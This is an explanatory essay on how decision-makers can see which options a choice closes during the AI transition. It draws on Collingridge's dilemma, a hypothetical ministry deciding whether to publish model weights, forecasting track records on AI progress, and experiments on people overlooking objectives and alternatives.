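# Seeing which options a decision closes when the outcome of the AI transition is unknown

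## The problem of deciding before the outcome is known

The AI transition is the shift from societies that run on human work to societies in which AI systems can do most of that work. Its usual milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows how power, work and institutions will be arranged afterwards. Ministers, company boards and legislatures still have to make decisions during the transition, and some of those decisions remove options that somebody would later have wanted. Decision theorists, economists, policy analysts and philosophers have each worked on parts of the problem of how to foresee these losses.

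### Where the transition might end

An equilibrium here is a stable arrangement of power, work and institutions in which the transition might end. Since 2025 a group of researchers has run workshops to look for a good one. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised the first, according to *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025). In their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025), they asked "which positive equilibria are stable, if any", and whether future civilisations have several distinct basins of attraction, meaning end states that each draw in civilisations that start near them.

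Whether there is one basin or several matters a good deal for anyone making choices now. If every path leads to the same equilibrium, the harm from a bad choice is temporary. If there are several equilibria, a modest push at the right moment could determine which one a society reaches and make the others unreachable.

Two of the talks show how much the answer may depend on details. As the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* recounts, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition sometimes pushes states to cut protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied with a game-theoretic argument that an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare can emerge under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. So the prospects of ordinary people might depend on the number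 of rival powers, which is hard to predict confidently decades ahead.

Duvenaud concluded afterwards that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". That was one organiser's opinion in the summer of 2025, and people have put forward plans since. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its subtitle describes it only as "the least bad plan we currently know of", and it requires two rival governments to act together. The third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026, still had on its agenda the question of what good stable states people might hope to reach, according to its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026).

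The uncertainty extends beyond alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people give them. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, the announcement of the second meeting, in December 2025, assumed that advanced AI would be controllable or alignable and focused on what comes next. Duvenaud gave the reason in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, saying that even if AI systems were aligned to particular people or groups, a civilisation might still head for outcomes that no one wants, such as growth for growth's sake.

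*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts the many attractive visions of the future into rough, overlapping clusters. In one, abundance makes cooperation more rewarding than conflict. In another, groups live by their own values and anyone may leave. In a third, humanity makes a bargain with its AI successors and accepts a bounded share of the universe. The survey's main criticism is that these visions tend to lack a theory of transition. They describe the outcome but not the dangerous period before it, when AI capabilities are advancing, it is unsettled who will hold power, and the decisions have to be made.

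### Options, and kinds of ignorance

An *option* is a course of action that some decision-maker could still take later. The decision-maker who loses an option is often not the one who closed it. A government, for example, can close off something that only a later parliament, or another country, would have wanted to do. *Foreclosure* is the loss of an option because of an earlier choice, including a choice to wait. *Irreversibility* is how difficult or expensive a choice is to undo, and some choices cannot be undone at all. A ministry can withdraw guidance in a week but might need years to rebuild an agency it has dissolved, and nobody can collect every copy of a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

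RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The AI transition seems to involve all three kinds of disagreement. People disagree about how AI capability, economic power and politics affect one another, how likely different outcomes are, and what would count as a good result. On the last point, the survey of positive visions observes that people who fear extreme misuse of AI will tolerate more concentrated power, while those who fear a permanent settlement on the wrong terms prefer to spread power out, even if this brings some disorder. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes these debates as polarized and aims to turn them towards concrete strategies.

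*Unawareness* means not having conceived of a possibility, or having conceived of it only in vague outline. Writers often treat it as part of deep uncertainty. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, quote the policy analyst Quade on factors for which we know nothing about the probabilities "and little more about the possible outcomes", which combines the two. A set of government scenarios shows why they are worth distinguishing.

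The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five scenarios for 2030, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a take-off in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It does not assign likelihoods to them. For the first edition, begun in 2023, the office picked five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as capability and geopolitics, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which produced 32 combinations. Analysts removed those that seemed incoherent or implausible, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

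An official who has the five scenarios but cannot tell which is coming faces deep uncertainty. The 27 combinations that dropped out are a milder worry, since somebody at least looked at them and the official could go back to the list. A development that lies on none of the five axes is a case of unawareness, because it never entered the grid and even a careful comparison of the 32 combinations would not reveal it. Better evidence can help the official tell listed futures apart, but it helps much less with an unlisted one, since nobody knows what evidence to collect.

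(The scenarios also leave out, by design, anything the British government might do, so that officials can test policies against them. Anyone who wants to know what a policy would foreclose has to work that out separately.)

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

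A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains how the dilemma arises. The effects of a new technology become visible only as firms deploy it at scale and people adjust their behaviour around it. By then, those firms and people have an interest in keeping the technology and resist attempts to change it. Because widespread use produces both the knowledge and the resistance, waiting alone does not resolve the dilemma. Writers on AI policy still use the idea. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse, because developers deploy it continuously in high-stakes settings where people may recognise the damage only after it is serious. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) applies the dilemma to when international regulators should act.

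Collingridge did not think the dilemma was fatal. He took error to be an unavoidable part of being human, and concluded that decision-makers should worry less about predicting a technology's effects and more about how easily they could correct a mistake. Genus and Stirling set out what this involves:

- Keep several technical options alive, so that society does not depend on any one of them.
- Prefer choices with a low *control cost*, the cost of applying a remedy once the choice turns out to be wrong. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, prefer low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less money.
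- Prefer technologies that are insensitive to error, where people discover and repair a mistake quickly and the final result is not much worse for it.
- Be suspicious of large units, long construction times, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure.

Smaller projects give up economies of scale. A plan to build many small power stations is easier to change than a plan to build a few huge ones, but the electricity may well be more expensive. Collingridge went so far as to hold that society ought to avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps.

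*Social Control of Technological Risks* objects that outcomes have been better than the dilemma suggests. Collingridge drew mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s, with nuclear power as his leading case, and industrial democracies have since managed many technological risks rather well. Sometimes the technology was new but the harm came through a familiar route, such as a known pollutant, so regulators understood the danger early enough. In other cases, such as nuclear power and civil aviation, engineers could build in redundant layers of safety, and competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or highly standardised machines. The United States has had one large-scale failure of a commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the article reports zero projected deaths from it.

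This seems right as a reply to anyone who thinks control is hopeless, but it is less comforting about AI. The article's list of hard cases includes newly identified causes of harm, risks that depend on how people and governments respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits all of those descriptions. The article also concedes that letting regulation lag and then catch up counts as success only where nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly. That excludes most of the cases that matter when asking which options a decision closes.

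Genus and Stirling acknowledge that Collingridge's remedy, which favors small steps, is poorly suited to problems that call for urgent and sweeping change. Some people already consider AI such a problem. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) asserts that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" as superintelligence approaches.

### A ministry with a model

Suppose a ministry owns a capable AI model. The model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and alter it. The ministry can publish the weights now. It can offer a controlled service for a year, in which users send requests to the ministry's own servers, and then decide whether to publish. Or it can resolve never to publish. The numbers in this example are illustrative, including the year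 of waiting and the payoffs used in a later calculation.

*Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), credits open models with enabling research and broadening access to powerful tools. It also points out that nobody can contain a model after its release, and that others can retrain it to bypass its safeguards. By publishing, the ministry would lose the power to withdraw the model, refuse particular users, or repair a dangerous flaw in every copy. Collingridge's warning signs would not reveal this, because uploading a file takes little time or capital and no specialised infrastructure. The problem shows up only in the control cost, since the ministry could not remedy a mistake however much it spent.

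Waiting a year can also close an option, even though it looks like the obvious choice and Collingridge would presumably have leaned towards it. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, less than a year behind the leading closed ones. So even if a ministry starts its trial with one of the best models in the world, someone else could publish an equally good one before the trial ends. If developers have built their products on that rival by then, the ministry can still publish its own model, but it can no longer publish the one that everyone else builds on, which may have been all it wanted from publishing. The rival's developers might also take less care over safeguards.

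The danger is easy to exaggerate, and acting on an exaggerated forecast can help make it come true. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which officials expanded supply to meet a generous forecast of demand, consumers adjusted to the extra supply, and demand rose as predicted. Similarly, a ministry that publishes early because it expects open models to dominate would help make them dominate.

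Never publishing is, on paper, the easiest of the three choices to reverse, although it sounds the most final, because a later minister can quickly change the policy. The lost time is harder to recover. Outside researchers will have spent those years studying other models, and a public alternative that might have shaped the market will come too late to do so.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models as one way governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. Because it may be impossible to know when the point of no return is near, Barnett recommends a conservative approach, and expects that preserving governments' options would require relatively little sacrifice today. This is a strong argument against publishing a model that might be catastrophically dangerous, but a weaker one against publishing a model that is merely capable. In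 the second case, the ministry does not know that holding back would sacrifice little, and holding back restrains nobody if a rival publishes something similar. Each of the three courses closes some options, and the ministry has to find out which ones before it can decide which loss to accept.

The ministry first makes forecasts, because some features of AI progress are far more predictable than others, and the predictable ones need not be treated as unknown. Next, it lists the options that each course would close, including other people's options. For each option, it asks whether anyone could reopen it and how much time, money and effort that would take, because an option that is easy to recover needs little protection. Calculating the value of keeping an option open is worthwhile only after these steps. The list will have gaps, so the ministry must also allow for possibilities nobody has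 thought of. It then chooses a course using a rule that does not require everyone to agree on probabilities, and writes a plan that specifies which measurements would make it change course. Most of the options at stake in the transition lie outside any one ministry's control. What a whole society could do to keep them open, and whether it should, are separate questions.

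## What can and cannot be forecast about AI

Before deciding whether to publish its model, the ministry would like to know how fast openly available models are improving, when somebody will publish one as good as its own, and whether power will end up widely shared or in the hands of a few firms if downloadable models spread everywhere. Forecasters have a much better record on some kinds of question than on others.

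*Measured trends* are quantities that people already record, such as the computing power (compute) used in training, the cost of running a model, and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Dated events*, such as a model winning a mathematics medal or a parliament passing a law, either have or have not happened by a given day. *End states* are features of the equilibrium, such as who holds power and what work remains for people.

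### Measured trends

The steadiest trends are in the inputs to AI models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for RAND, reports that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. *Scaling laws* describe how performance improves with compute. In the simplest form, a model's error L falls with compute C as L ∝ C^(−a), where a is a small constant, so each doubling of compute multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−a). Such laws have held over several orders of magnitude.

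Trends in what models can do are harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks a *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes on half of its attempts, measured by the hours a human professional would need. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. A later post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A planner can therefore trust the rate of growth more than the current level.

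The main evidence on whether people can do better than extending a trend line comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first scores.

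Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but still did not beat trend extrapolation. These comparisons somewhat overstate how well the algorithms forecast, since many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

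On AI, both groups expected too little. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
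| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These are only four questions, and they are so closely related that one mistaken belief about the pace of language models would have spoiled all four answers. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so simply assuming that technology arrives sooner than people think would not correct their errors. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

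### When a trend breaks

Extrapolation assumes that whatever has driven a trend will continue to drive it. In one example from November 2026, that assumption failed badly even for a quantity that a company measures precisely on its own computers.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a short piece of text. *Pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's previously private figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until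 February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability a model gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year before that date and about 17% a year after it.

Anyone who extrapolated the earlier trend at the end of 2025 would have misjudged the rate of progress in 2026 by a factor of seven.

The size of the break is uncertain. METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

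Its cause matters more to a planner, because different causes imply different futures. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then made two years of ordinary research progress at once. If so, the line should flatten again. Alternatively, AI systems may now be speeding up AI research, in which case the line could get steeper. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing about an investigation of Anthropic, observes that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A few months of data after a break are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and gw's seems at least as plausible for OpenAI's curve.

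It is also unclear how much a break in loss matters. Techkoll reports that two indices of model capability, METR's own and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no break where loss does. One reason may be that loss leaves out a good deal. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

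The capability measures also had breaks, at other times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted data not used to fit them, on four metrics. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in late 2026, breaks the industry trend down by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. If so, the industry trend was for a while the trend of whichever company led, and anyone extrapolating it was in effect forecasting that company's progress.

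Suppose, for illustration, that the ministry's model has a time horizon four times as long as the best downloadable model's. (Errors in the human times should largely cancel in this ratio.) If open models' time horizons double every seven months, they will catch up in 14 months, so the ministry can finish its year-long trial while still ahead and keep the option it meant to protect by waiting. If the horizons grow tenfold a year, open models will catch up in about seven months. Somebody else will then publish an equal model before the trial ends, and the ministry will lose that option.

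### Dated events

Predicting a date from a trend makes the problem worse. If a quantity has a distance d left to go and moves at a rate r, the wait is d/r, so a sevenfold error in the rate causes a sevenfold error in the wait. The timing of many events also depends on somebody's decision. For example, a model can be good enough to win a medal in a mathematics contest months before any company enters it in one.

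The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), collects monthly forecasts from a standing panel over three years to track how people change their minds. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. One question asked for the probability that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

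In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave 60%. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put it at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. Across all the panel's questions, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

About a year later, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as gw mentions in passing. This does not show that the panel was badly calibrated, since events with a 60% chance should happen more often than not. But an expert who spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have put only about four percentage points on the first year. A university that read the forecast as "probably in the 2030s" would have planned its mathematics department around the wrong decade.

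The arrival of AGI is the date that gets the most attention, and much of the disagreement about it is over what the word means. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though the two descriptions sound nearly alike. Prediction platforms need a criterion that somebody can check. Such a criterion is usually narrower and easier to meet than the general idea of AGI, so their dates are probably too early.

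The review recommends keeping three dates apart: when a capability first exists, when people deploy it widely, and when it measurably changes society. In American manufacturing, gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. (The tournament's scored questions did not cover AI legislation, so they are no guide to forecasting a law.)

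### Why skill on trends does not carry over to end states

Some of the tournament's questions concerned risks up to 2100. The institute compared people's views of those risks with their accuracy on the 38 short-range questions. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A planner who wants to know how the transition will end therefore cannot find out by adopting the opinion of the best short-range forecasters.

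We would expect this if forecasting skill comes from practice. People who forecast compute have more than fifteen years of data and get feedback every few months, but nobody has seen even one society pass through the AI transition. Sarma and colleagues warn that the usual comparison, electrification, may mislead because software spreads almost instantly and sufficiently capable AI systems might help deploy themselves. They also find that colleagues with a shared background and the same evidence still disagree sharply about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. More data of the same kind may not resolve that disagreement.

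Forecasts also change behaviour, which changes the outcome. The firms that spend most on AI infrastructure often make the boldest claims about timelines, so their forecasts and spending support each other. Changes in behaviour can also distort trends. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Lorica relays Anthropic's worry that a limit on pretraining would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and that loss would then stop tracking what it used to.

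When a trend changes, the next measurement at least shows the change. End states are harder to forecast because people's decisions determine who holds power after the transition, and those decisions are based partly on forecasts of who will hold it. A government that becomes convinced that one company will dominate may nationalise it, regulate it or sign a long contract with it, and each response leads to a different outcome. Collingridge's hedging circle in energy planning was a mild case of the same circularity.

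Finally, a forecast such as "power is widely shared" has no set date for scoring, and two honest observers could look at the same society and disagree about whether it is true. Forecasters have invented substitutes for such questions. In one tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. A LEAP question about scenarios of AI progress used *intersubjective resolution*, in which people's later judgements settle the question because no measurement can. Such questions are easy to misread. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after readers found an error in how it had framed the answers. Even a perfect score on these questions would show only that someone can predict the opinions of a philosopher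 or a panel.

The order of events also makes the outcome hard to forecast. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares several paths. In one, AI changes little until a sudden leap to superintelligence. In another, it first transforms the economy, and in a third, it first improves how people find information and coordinate. On each path, different groups are in charge, with different tools, when the hardest decisions have to be made. This is path dependence, meaning that later outcomes depend on the order and timing of earlier events. A forecast of the end state has to get the intermediate steps roughly right, as well as what people do at each one.

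### The case for using timelines anyway

AGI timelines still have some value. Sarma and colleagues emphasise that estimates from quite different methods have all moved earlier, and they take this consistency as a stronger signal than any one method could give. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The best-known model based on compute put the median around 2050 when it came out in 2020, and newer data moves its central estimate to around 2030.

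The methods may be less independent than they look, since the forecasters all see the same model releases and read the same reports. The long run of revisions in one direction also suggests that they were slow to absorb the evidence, because if they could see that their estimates would keep falling, they should have lowered them already. Critics have long complained that experts always place AGI 15 to 25 years away.

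The last complaint doesn't fit the recent numbers well. Metaculus put AGI fifty years away in 2020 and seven years away in 2026, so the horizon has moved closer, not receded. If slow updating explains this, that is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the current median, not to ignore the median. The objection about independence seems right, so agreement among the three methods should count for less than it would if they were independent, but it is still some evidence.

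Planners can use timelines to judge how soon they need to be ready. This matters when an action has a long *lead time*, the time between deciding to act and the action taking effect. Suppose the ministry would need four years to build a team able to test dangerous models (again an invented figure). If AGI could plausibly arrive within four years, the ministry has to start now, and it can conclude this without any view about who will hold power afterwards. Sarma and colleagues make a similar comparison with defence planners, who prepare for a war they consider unlikely without first agreeing on its probability.

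Officials have made little use of forecasts, partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a minister judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. Conditional questions are more useful. The ministry would learn more by asking "How many outside teams will be studying the model in a year if we publish, and how many if we do not?" than by asking when AGI will arrive.

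According to the review, the underlying work is still weak. The field lacks a stock of resolved forecasts to calibrate against, benchmarks that are hard to game and do not saturate quickly, continuous tracking of what AI systems can do, and independent tests of the most influential models of AI progress. Measurement may also be getting harder, as METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

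### Which forecasts a plan may lean on

A plan can reasonably rely on a forecast if someone will be able to check the forecast before the plan requires an irreversible step.

Most measured trends pass this test. During its trial year, the ministry can test the best downloadable model every month and see whether the gap is closing as expected. Because trends can break, it should check its plan against at least two slopes, those from before and after the latest break, and be suspicious of any plan that works on only one.

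A dated event passes only if the plan would also work even if the event comes much earlier than the median forecast. A median date without a range is of little use here. The tournament and the Millennium Prize question are both reasons to leave a wide margin on the early side.

Forecasts of end states nearly always fail. If the ministry publishes because it believes that open models will spread power widely, it takes an irreversible step on the first day, and nobody could check the belief for years, if ever. The ministry should not decide by putting a probability on "widely shared power". It can still describe several end states and ask what each would require, as in scenario exercises, and it can choose between courses with decision rules that need no forecast.

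The rule is demanding and favours waiting, which has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that if AGI-level systems arrive in the late 2020s, there may be little time to watch the evidence and adjust. The ministry can partly compensate by checking more often. If even monthly checks would come too late, the ministry is deciding without a forecast and should admit it. It can still work out which options each course would close, because that depends much less on knowing how the transition ends.

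## Listing the options a choice would close

Experiments on much simpler decisions suggest that if knowledgeable officials met to list the options that publishing, waiting or refusing would close, they would miss many of them, possibly half of those they would later agree were important.

### What people leave out

Economists call the value of whatever a choice displaces its *opportunity cost*. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, tested whether shoppers think about it without prompting. They asked 150 students to imagine finding a DVD they wanted at $14.99. Some students could buy it or "not buy" it, while others could buy it or "keep the $14.99 for other purchases". Both wordings describe the same act, but 75% of the first group would buy the DVD, compared with 55% of the second. In a test with real money, students who had just earned $10 chose between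 a $10 metal mug and a $3.99 ceramic one. Mentioning the $6.01 they would have left after buying the ceramic mug raised the share who chose it from 40% to 60%.

Thinking harder did not help much in another of the experiments, in which Yale students chose between two stereos and half of them first listed every advantage and disadvantage they could think of. A reminder about the leftover cash shifted choices in both groups. Without one, only 13% of the students who wrote lists mentioned anything else the money could buy.

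The effect is real but smaller than it first looked. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, pooled 39 experiments and found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, while the original experiments had suggested 0.45 to 0.85. They also found signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished. Excluding the original experiments removes those signs and lowers the average to 0.16. An effect of 0.16 would, by a rough conversion, have cut the share of people buying the DVD from 75% to about 69%.

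Few of the pooled experiments concern public policy. Of these, one found no effect, one a moderate effect and one quite a large effect. *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy* (Persson and Tinghög, 2020) reported the moderate effect. Its 957 participants included international experts on setting priorities in health care. Participants playing policy makers were six to ten percentage points less likely to fund a health programme when reminded that the money could go to other programmes. Nearly all the choices in this literature are hypothetical.

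The ministry may as well say in its briefing that every course has alternatives, but it shouldn't expect this to change many minds. It would also still have to name the alternatives, which is the harder part of the job.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can name what they want from a decision. In their first study, 62 business students wrote down every objective that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice they had all made. The students then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a master list of 28 and matched these to the ones they had written. The average student ticked 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of them unaided. Most students (71%) had missed at least one of their own top five.

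In a later study, 28 students who were choosing a summer internship had a week to think, with a reminder partway through, but still missed an average of 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point scale, they gave the missed objectives an average importance of 6.8, against 7.4 for those they had listed. Senior executives did no better with a professional interviewer. Keeney spent about an hour with each of 12 executives at Seagate Software, prompted them with categories, and let them revise their answers afterwards. Their combined list had 39 objectives, of which the average executive had named 14, or 36%.

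Ticking an item on somebody else's list is easy, and some students may have ticked extra items to look thorough. Bond and colleagues reply that the answers were anonymous and that nobody would rate such extra items as important. An irrelevant objective they included in the internship ratings scored only 2.9. They concede they have no direct evidence that the gaps led to worse decisions.

These gaps matter because people who forget an objective also overlook the options that serve it. If the ministry's officials write down "help researchers" and "prevent misuse" but forget "give hospitals a model they can run themselves", they will not notice when a choice rules that out.

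People also overlook courses of action. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that when the full set of alternatives was not obvious, people identified fewer than half of theirs, and the ones they missed were on average as good as the ones they identified. In four further studies, prompting people with their objectives produced more and better alternatives. Siebert (2016), in *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, reports that experience also helps but does not make the prompts redundant. The ministry should therefore write down its objectives before its options, then ask what someone might later want to do about each objective.

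### Overpaying for the options in view

There is also evidence of the opposite mistake. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Each player had 100 clicks. Clicking inside a room paid a few cents, while clicking another door moved the player to that room but paid nothing. All three rooms paid the same on average, so after a little exploring, players had no reason to switch rooms.

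The doors stayed open for some players. For the others, each click shrank the doors of the two unoccupied rooms by a fifteenth, and a door ignored for 15 clicks vanished for good. Players with vanishing doors switched rooms 16.7 times on average, against 7.5 for players with permanent ones, and gave up 14% of their possible earnings instead of 8%. Some of that switching was sensible exploration. But the threat of losing a door still made people switch more when Shin and Ariely told them in advance that the rooms paid the same on average. The threat also increased switching when each switch cost three cents in addition to using up a click.

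In the last experiment, some players could bring back a vanished door free of charge, which made its disappearance harmless. They still switched doors about 10 times, compared with 6 for players whose doors never vanished and 13 for players whose doors vanished permanently. Shin and Ariely conclude that people were avoiding the experience of loss more than they were protecting their flexibility.

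The participants were recruited around a campus and played for cents, so a ministry might behave better. Still, people overlook options that nobody mentions and give up too much to keep options they can see disappearing. The ministry can see one of its options shrink every month, as the best downloadable model gets closer to its own, and officials will probably talk mostly about that. They get no similar monthly information about the options that hospitals or foreign governments are about to lose.

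Listing the options a choice would close can do some harm. It makes the loss of each option visible, and officials may then defend that option even if it is worth little. The list should record what each course of action would close, and officials should decide later how much to give up to keep any of those options open.

### Who could do what, before and after

How officials go about writing the list affects its length. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship, about six each, and then tried different ways of getting them to add more. Students asked only to review their lists added 0.55 objectives on average. Students who first read that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives added 2.77. Those who read the same warning and were asked for at least nine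 more added 4.87. In these last two groups, the added objectives were about as important as the original ones.

In another experiment, students who saw four sample objectives before starting missed 10.8 of their own, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none, presumably because the samples steered their thinking in one direction. Group discussion may have the same effect. So each official should write a list alone, without examples, then try to double it before comparing it with colleagues' lists.

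Each entry should name a party and something that party could do, because an entry like "flexibility" or "public trust" is too vague to check. For each entry, the officials ask whether the party could still do it after each course of action. The table shows part of an illustrative result.

| Party | What it could still do | Publish now | Run a service for a year | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
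| Ministry | Withdraw the model or repair every copy | Closes | Stays open | Stays open |
| Ministry | Publish the model that other developers build on | Used now | Closes if a rival publishes first | Closes |
| Outside researchers | Examine and alter the weights | Available now | Delayed by a year or more | Closes while the policy lasts |
| Hospitals | Run the model without sending patient records elsewhere | Available now | Delayed by a year or more | Closes while the policy lasts |
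| Other governments | Ask the ministry to cut off a dangerous user | Closes | Stays open | Not needed |
| A later minister | Choose again among all three courses | Closes | Stays open | Stays open, but publishing may achieve less |

By its own account, the ministry loses little by refusing to publish the model, and most of the options this closes belong to researchers and hospitals. A ministry that listed only its own options would be biased towards keeping the model to itself and would probably mistake that bias for caution.

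People who work in hospitals are best placed to fill in the hospitals' row. Bond and colleagues advise public agencies to ask each affected group for its own list of objectives, merge the lists, and show each group what became of its entries. The same procedure should work for options, though it takes time and reveals to rival developers what the ministry is considering. Some parties, such as a government that will not be elected for another ten years, cannot take part, so an official has to stand in for them.

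### Working backwards from different endings

Officials who start from the present tend to find losses that arrive soon. They can find others by describing several very different arrangements in which the transition might end and asking what each would need to have in place today. In *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, Popper (2022) recounts that American defence planners do something similar. They describe future contingencies and work back to the equipment, skills and readiness that the armed forces would need.

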